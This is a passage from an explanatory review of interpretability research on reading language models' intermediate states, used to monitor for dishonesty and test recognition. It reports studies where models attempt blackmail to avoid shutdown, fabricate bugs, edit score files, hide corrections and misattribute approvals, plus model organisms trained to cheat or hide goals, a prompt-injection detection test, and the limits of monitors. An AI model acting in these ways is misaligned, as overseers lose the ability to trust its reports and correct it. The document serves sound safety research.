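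Liang and Pan explain this by how many of the earlier steps the model needs. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible results. This discards most of the information about the earlier number, so a model can often find the answer from the last few steps. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except a multiple of the divisor loses no information, so every earlier input still matters. With prime divisors, accuracy fell and the intermediate numbers became hard or impossible to read. Training on the answer therefore produced readable steps on short problems but didn't make the model carry out the full sequence on longer ones.

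### When the output is an action

Reinforcement learning changes what the final score means. The model writes a reply, and a reward measures how good it was. In a simple version, each token a that the model wrote has the loss

loss = −A · log p(a)

where A is positive if the reply did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The gradient at the logits is A(p − y), with y now marking the token the model itself chose. It then travels back through the same readout and the same path as before, so intermediate states still have no targets.

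After a model is trained with rewards, its next-token probabilities describe what it tends to write rather than estimate how a text would continue. A lens applied to the model also shows this tendency. The model can develop an intermediate result because it leads to rewarded replies, even if that result would be useless for predicting anyone else's text.

Post-training also usually scores only the assistant's replies. The states at the user's words then no longer have to predict the next word, and only losses from the reply reach them, through attention. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses this freed capacity for the assistant's own assessments. They compared a post-trained model with its base model on a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. At the word "is", before any request, the post-trained model's Jacobian-lens readings included "safe" if the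 dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's readings were words like "pain" and "now" for both doses.

A similar difference appeared on nine messages that mentioned a bereavement. Words of sympathy appeared in the base model's readings once it began to reply, but they often appeared in the post-trained model's readings while it was still processing the message. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning.

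### Training what the model would say if asked

If losses on later tokens shape a model's earlier states, then training only what the model would say about a situation afterwards could change how it handles that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and called the method counterfactual reflection training.

They let the model work on ten thousand tasks, cut each transcript off at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words. They removed the principles from the final examples and computed the loss only on the reflection, so the model never trained on better behaviour in the task itself. In the tests,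 nobody asked it to reflect.

One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one in the code. The model had to write a short progress report. Another language model graded each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win a bigger fee. Here a score of 0 meant that the model refused and told the user.

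| Average score (lower is more honest) | Fabricated bugs | Deceptive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethics directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, the Jacobian lens also showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often in the middle layers, before the model had written anything. For each test, the researchers ablated the directions of the ethics-related words that had increased most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

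On the fabricated bugs, ablating those directions undid almost all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is strong evidence that the new honesty depended on them. On the deceptive roles, the ablation worsened the trained model's score by 0.18 and the original model's by 0.10. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model was still 0.25 better, about three-quarters of the full improvement of 0.33. Most of the gain on that test must therefore have come from something else.

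Gurnee and colleagues take the result as support for their view that a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak. A simpler possible explanation is that the gradient of the loss on the reflection flows back through attention to the states in the transcript, just as gradients from later words do in pretraining. Fine-tuning on thousands of thoughtful passages about honesty might also make a model more honest in general, regardless of which transcripts preceded them. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated transcripts would show how much the pairing matters.

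## What intermediate states can tell someone checking a model

Someone checking a model for dishonest or dangerous behaviour usually has only its text, which can leave out what matters most. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

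In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda still considers written reasoning very useful for monitoring, because models have to write down some steps when they solve hard problems. As models do more in a single pass, they could leave more of the worrying steps unwritten, and a checker would then have to look for them in the intermediate states.

### Early uses of the logit lens and the tuned lens

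In 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave language models classification tasks with worked examples that had wrong labels. They read each layer with the logit lens and found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by the wrong labels than the final output was. The original tuned lens study got similar results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens works badly. On one dataset, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

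The early readings were more accurate when judged by the datasets' own labels. It is less clear that the models computed the right answer and then overrode it, because the misleading examples may not yet have affected the early layers.

The same tuned lens study tried to detect prompt injection from how predictions change across layers. The researchers ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the lens's log-probability for each option at every layer, and fitted standard outlier detectors using only the prompts without that message.

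A common score for detectors is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case (here, a prompt with an injection) ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One of the detectors scored about 1 on five tasks and 0.64 to 0.81 on the other four. But a method that used no lens, and only measured how unusual the middle-layer state was, did as well or better on eight of the nine tasks. So someone who only wants to detect injections may not need readable tokens.

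Researchers have also studied newer models that hold an answer but don't give it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B and erased the direction of the false answer on 25 prompts where the model suppressed the right answer. The same procedure with the logit lens recovered much less in the late intermediate layers. The test is small, 18 of the prompts use the same kind of framing, and the erasure made three responses worse.

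*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the lens to look for disbelief by counting how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the middle-layer readings while a model writes about a stated fact. For the original model, these words appeared well above the baseline when the fact was false, which shows that the lens can detect disbelief in this setting. For a model trained to accept facts inside a special tag, a false fact gave much the same readings as a true one. But the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so training could have moved the disbelief to directions that this lens doesn't read, rather than removing it.

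### Recognising a staged scenario

The most detailed audits so far are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "black" (the start of "blackmail") at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

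Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it recognised the test, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for 28 tokens related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

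| | Normal model | Directions ablated |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The researchers had written the scenario, so they knew it was a test, and the blackmail attempts were visible in the output. They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. That can't have been the only cause, because the ablated model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

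Nanda doubts the ablation more than the readings. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may act differently. The ablation might therefore work by changing the written reasoning rather than by removing the model's unstated recognition that it is in a test.

The original runs give some evidence against this. In about 52 of them the model didn't mention a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those either. If leaving out the remark were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would be only about 2%. Nanda also expects that some real effect remains. But the runs without the remark may differ from the others in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

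### Audits where the transcript shows what happened

The other audits of released models also begin with something the researchers could establish without the lens.

| What happened | What the lens showed | What the researchers knew independently |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 received search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, and ignored them | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | The auditor had invented the results |
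| Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and planted one | "panic", then "fake" | The transcript contains the planted bug |
| Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | The transcript contains the edit |
| Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong result | "hiding", "secret" | The tool's result and the model's answer differ |
| Opus 4.6 presented a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | The transcript shows who gave the approval |

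The lens is most useful in the first case. Opus 4.5 ignored the search results and reported made-up research progress instead. This could have been carelessness, but the lens output suggested that the model had interpreted the results as an attack. Nanda wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

In the other cases, a reader can already see the misconduct in the transcript. The lens mainly adds information about timing. For example, "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. Nanda treats these cases as circumstantial evidence that the lens could work as a monitor, and expects many false positives. A few striking transcripts can't show how often "fake" or "secret" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong.

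An experiment on preferences has better controls. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings just after that option, and much less when they started the reply with the preferred option or a factual error. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. The researchers knew the model's true preference from its earlier answers, and the objection never appeared in its text.

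### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also test a method by training a fault into a model, which they then call a model organism, and checking whether the method finds the fault. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on two model organisms.

MacDiarmid and colleagues built the first model by fine-tuning a model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then training it on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. It learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, started each reply with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten readings. These words were common in the misaligned model and almost absent from a comparison model trained without either step. No version gave a signal on requests unrelated to coding.

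The signal was already substantial after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage the lens may have been detecting the subject of the documents rather than an intention to cheat. Nanda isn't particularly impressed by this result either, because this kind of misalignment probably has a prominent direction that many methods could find.

Marks and colleagues gave the second organism the goal of exploiting biases in the reward models that score its replies, while hiding this from users. One such bias favours recipes with chocolate. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies to many kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word in the comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

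Nanda finds this very impressive, because teams of researchers had taken a long time to discover the same goal. But training a model organism can make it represent its narrow subject all the time, and a goal that arose by accident might leave fainter traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how interpretable an organism is depends strongly on how its makers trained it. Success on one organism is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and even weaker evidence of success on ordinary models.

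### Scoring recognition on a large scale

To measure a model's recognition of tests automatically, Gurnee and colleagues scored each lens reading by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". They compared this score with the results of a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns an intermediate state into a written description. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The lens score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUC of 0.853.

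The score would be a poor alarm on its own because flagged positions are so rare. With an AUC of 0.853, a threshold that catches 80% of them could also flag 25% of the others. Over the whole set, that would give about 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. Six of 16 real evaluations also scored no higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether the other tool was right. Nanda isn't fully convinced that it reliably detects when a model recognizes a test, but thinks the agreement somewhat supports both methods. If the lens indicated that a model recognized a test during a known evaluation, Nanda would become moderately more confident that the model had noticed.

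Donnelly and colleagues created a label that doesn't depend on another interpretability tool. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was in an evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94% on one set of harmful requests. Telling it that it was not in an evaluation reduced the share to below 1% on every dataset in the comparison.

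The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the state just before the model began to reason. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a state.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
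|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Even these figures overstate performance, since the Jacobian lens column comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readings. The scoring method they took from Anthropic had a median of 0.53. The reasoning problems also contain a clue to the sign, because their prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

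The failure may be partly due to what the sign measures. It tended to appear where the original model would have said that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where it would have suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. The words "fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged blackmail plot better than an exam question. Still, current methods mostly fail the best available test of whether they can tell from the states that a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

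### What survives in the final logits

Some information that a model leaves out of its answer still reaches the final logits. *What do your logits know?* measured how much by showing three models pictures and asking for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Many of the pictures were computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, so the researchers knew exactly what each contained. They trained probes to recover details from the intermediate states, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" across all layers, and from the final logits.

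The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on these scenes. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe could use | Object's colour | Object's size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best intermediate state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
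| As many final logits as the lens gives numbers | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| The same, but with only the top 20 visible | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain little information about the rest of the picture, but a few dozen more reveal roughly as much about the object as the tuned lens does. Many companies let customers see the top 20 logits, so an outsider could recover details that the reply leaves out. Probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

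This is good news for a checker who can't see the intermediate states, though those states still show more about the rest of the scene.

### What monitoring costs

The computation needed to run the Jacobian lens depends mostly on how many words it scores. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer adds about 17% to the computation for each generated token. Scoring it at all 24 layers takes about four times as much computation as running the model. Scoring only 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2%. Fitting the lens to 100 texts took 40 minutes on a single L4 graphics processor.

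The percentages should be lower in large models, where scoring the vocabulary is a smaller share of the computation. By the same arithmetic, scoring the full vocabulary at 24 layers would add roughly 40% to the computation in a model with 80 layers, states of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

The short word list saves computation, but the monitor can detect only the words somebody thought to include. The monitor also needs an absolute score for each word. If it applies softmax to a list of violent words alone, their probabilities must add up to one, so some violent word will score highly even when the user asks about the weather.

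*Silent Alarm* (2026) reads a model's state once per prompt, after the model has processed the prompt and before it writes anything, to measure whether it detects danger. This replaces generating several hundred tokens and having a second model grade them, so it takes less compute. The response still needs checking, because a model can detect a dangerous request and comply anyway.

### What a monitor can miss

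Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of these two, a user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoders indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing related to Russian before that word, so the auditor using it rejected the claim.

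The lens may have missed the concept, or the concept may be an artifact of the autoencoders. The answers treated as correct came from earlier work with the autoencoders, so the comparison favours the autoencoders and can't show which explanation is right.

A harmful plan might also have no single-token name, or a behaviour might become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. They recommend using it alongside other methods to flag transcripts for review. That seems the right use for it, as long as nobody treats an unflagged transcript as safe.

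### Combining a reading, an intervention and a control

Suppose "fake" and "simulation" appear in the lens's output while a model reads a safety test. A checker might suspect that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting such hypotheses than at confirming them, so the checker would need more evidence.

The checker first has to find out whether the reading is unusual, by fixing the words, layers and positions in advance and then comparing the score with the scores for unrelated words and for real conversations. It also helps to rewrite the test to look like an ordinary request and compare the scores. When Gurnee and colleagues did this, their score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and significantly on eight. The checker should also test whether something as simple as the prompt's first word predicts the score equally well.

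Next comes an intervention, such as ablating the directions for those words and running the test many times. Two controls would make the result much easier to interpret:

- Ablating the same number of directions for unrelated words shows how much any edit of this size changes the behaviour.
- Preventing the model from writing the words, while leaving its intermediate states alone, tests Nanda's alternative explanation. If bad behaviour rises after the ablation but not after the ban, the change in wording can't be the whole cause.

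Gurnee and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was most active on technical prose but gave "fake" and "fraud" when read through the lens. Suppressing this feature reduced the number of blackmail runs in which the model said it was being tested from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. This supports the link between the internal representation and the remark, but it doesn't show what the model would then do.

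The outputs need careful grading too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* describes a count of corrections that includes answers that were already right and answers that got worse. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, a blinded language model compares steered and unsteered texts and has to identify the planted quirk itself, so the researchers' expectations are less likely to influence the result.

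If the lens doesn't show a concept, the model may not represent it, or the lens may be unable to read it. To tell which, the checker needs a control, a case where the same model certainly represents the concept and the lens finds it. Even a successful control covers only similar cases. A lens that finds "fictional" in a staged blackmail plot may still miss that the model recognizes an exam question.
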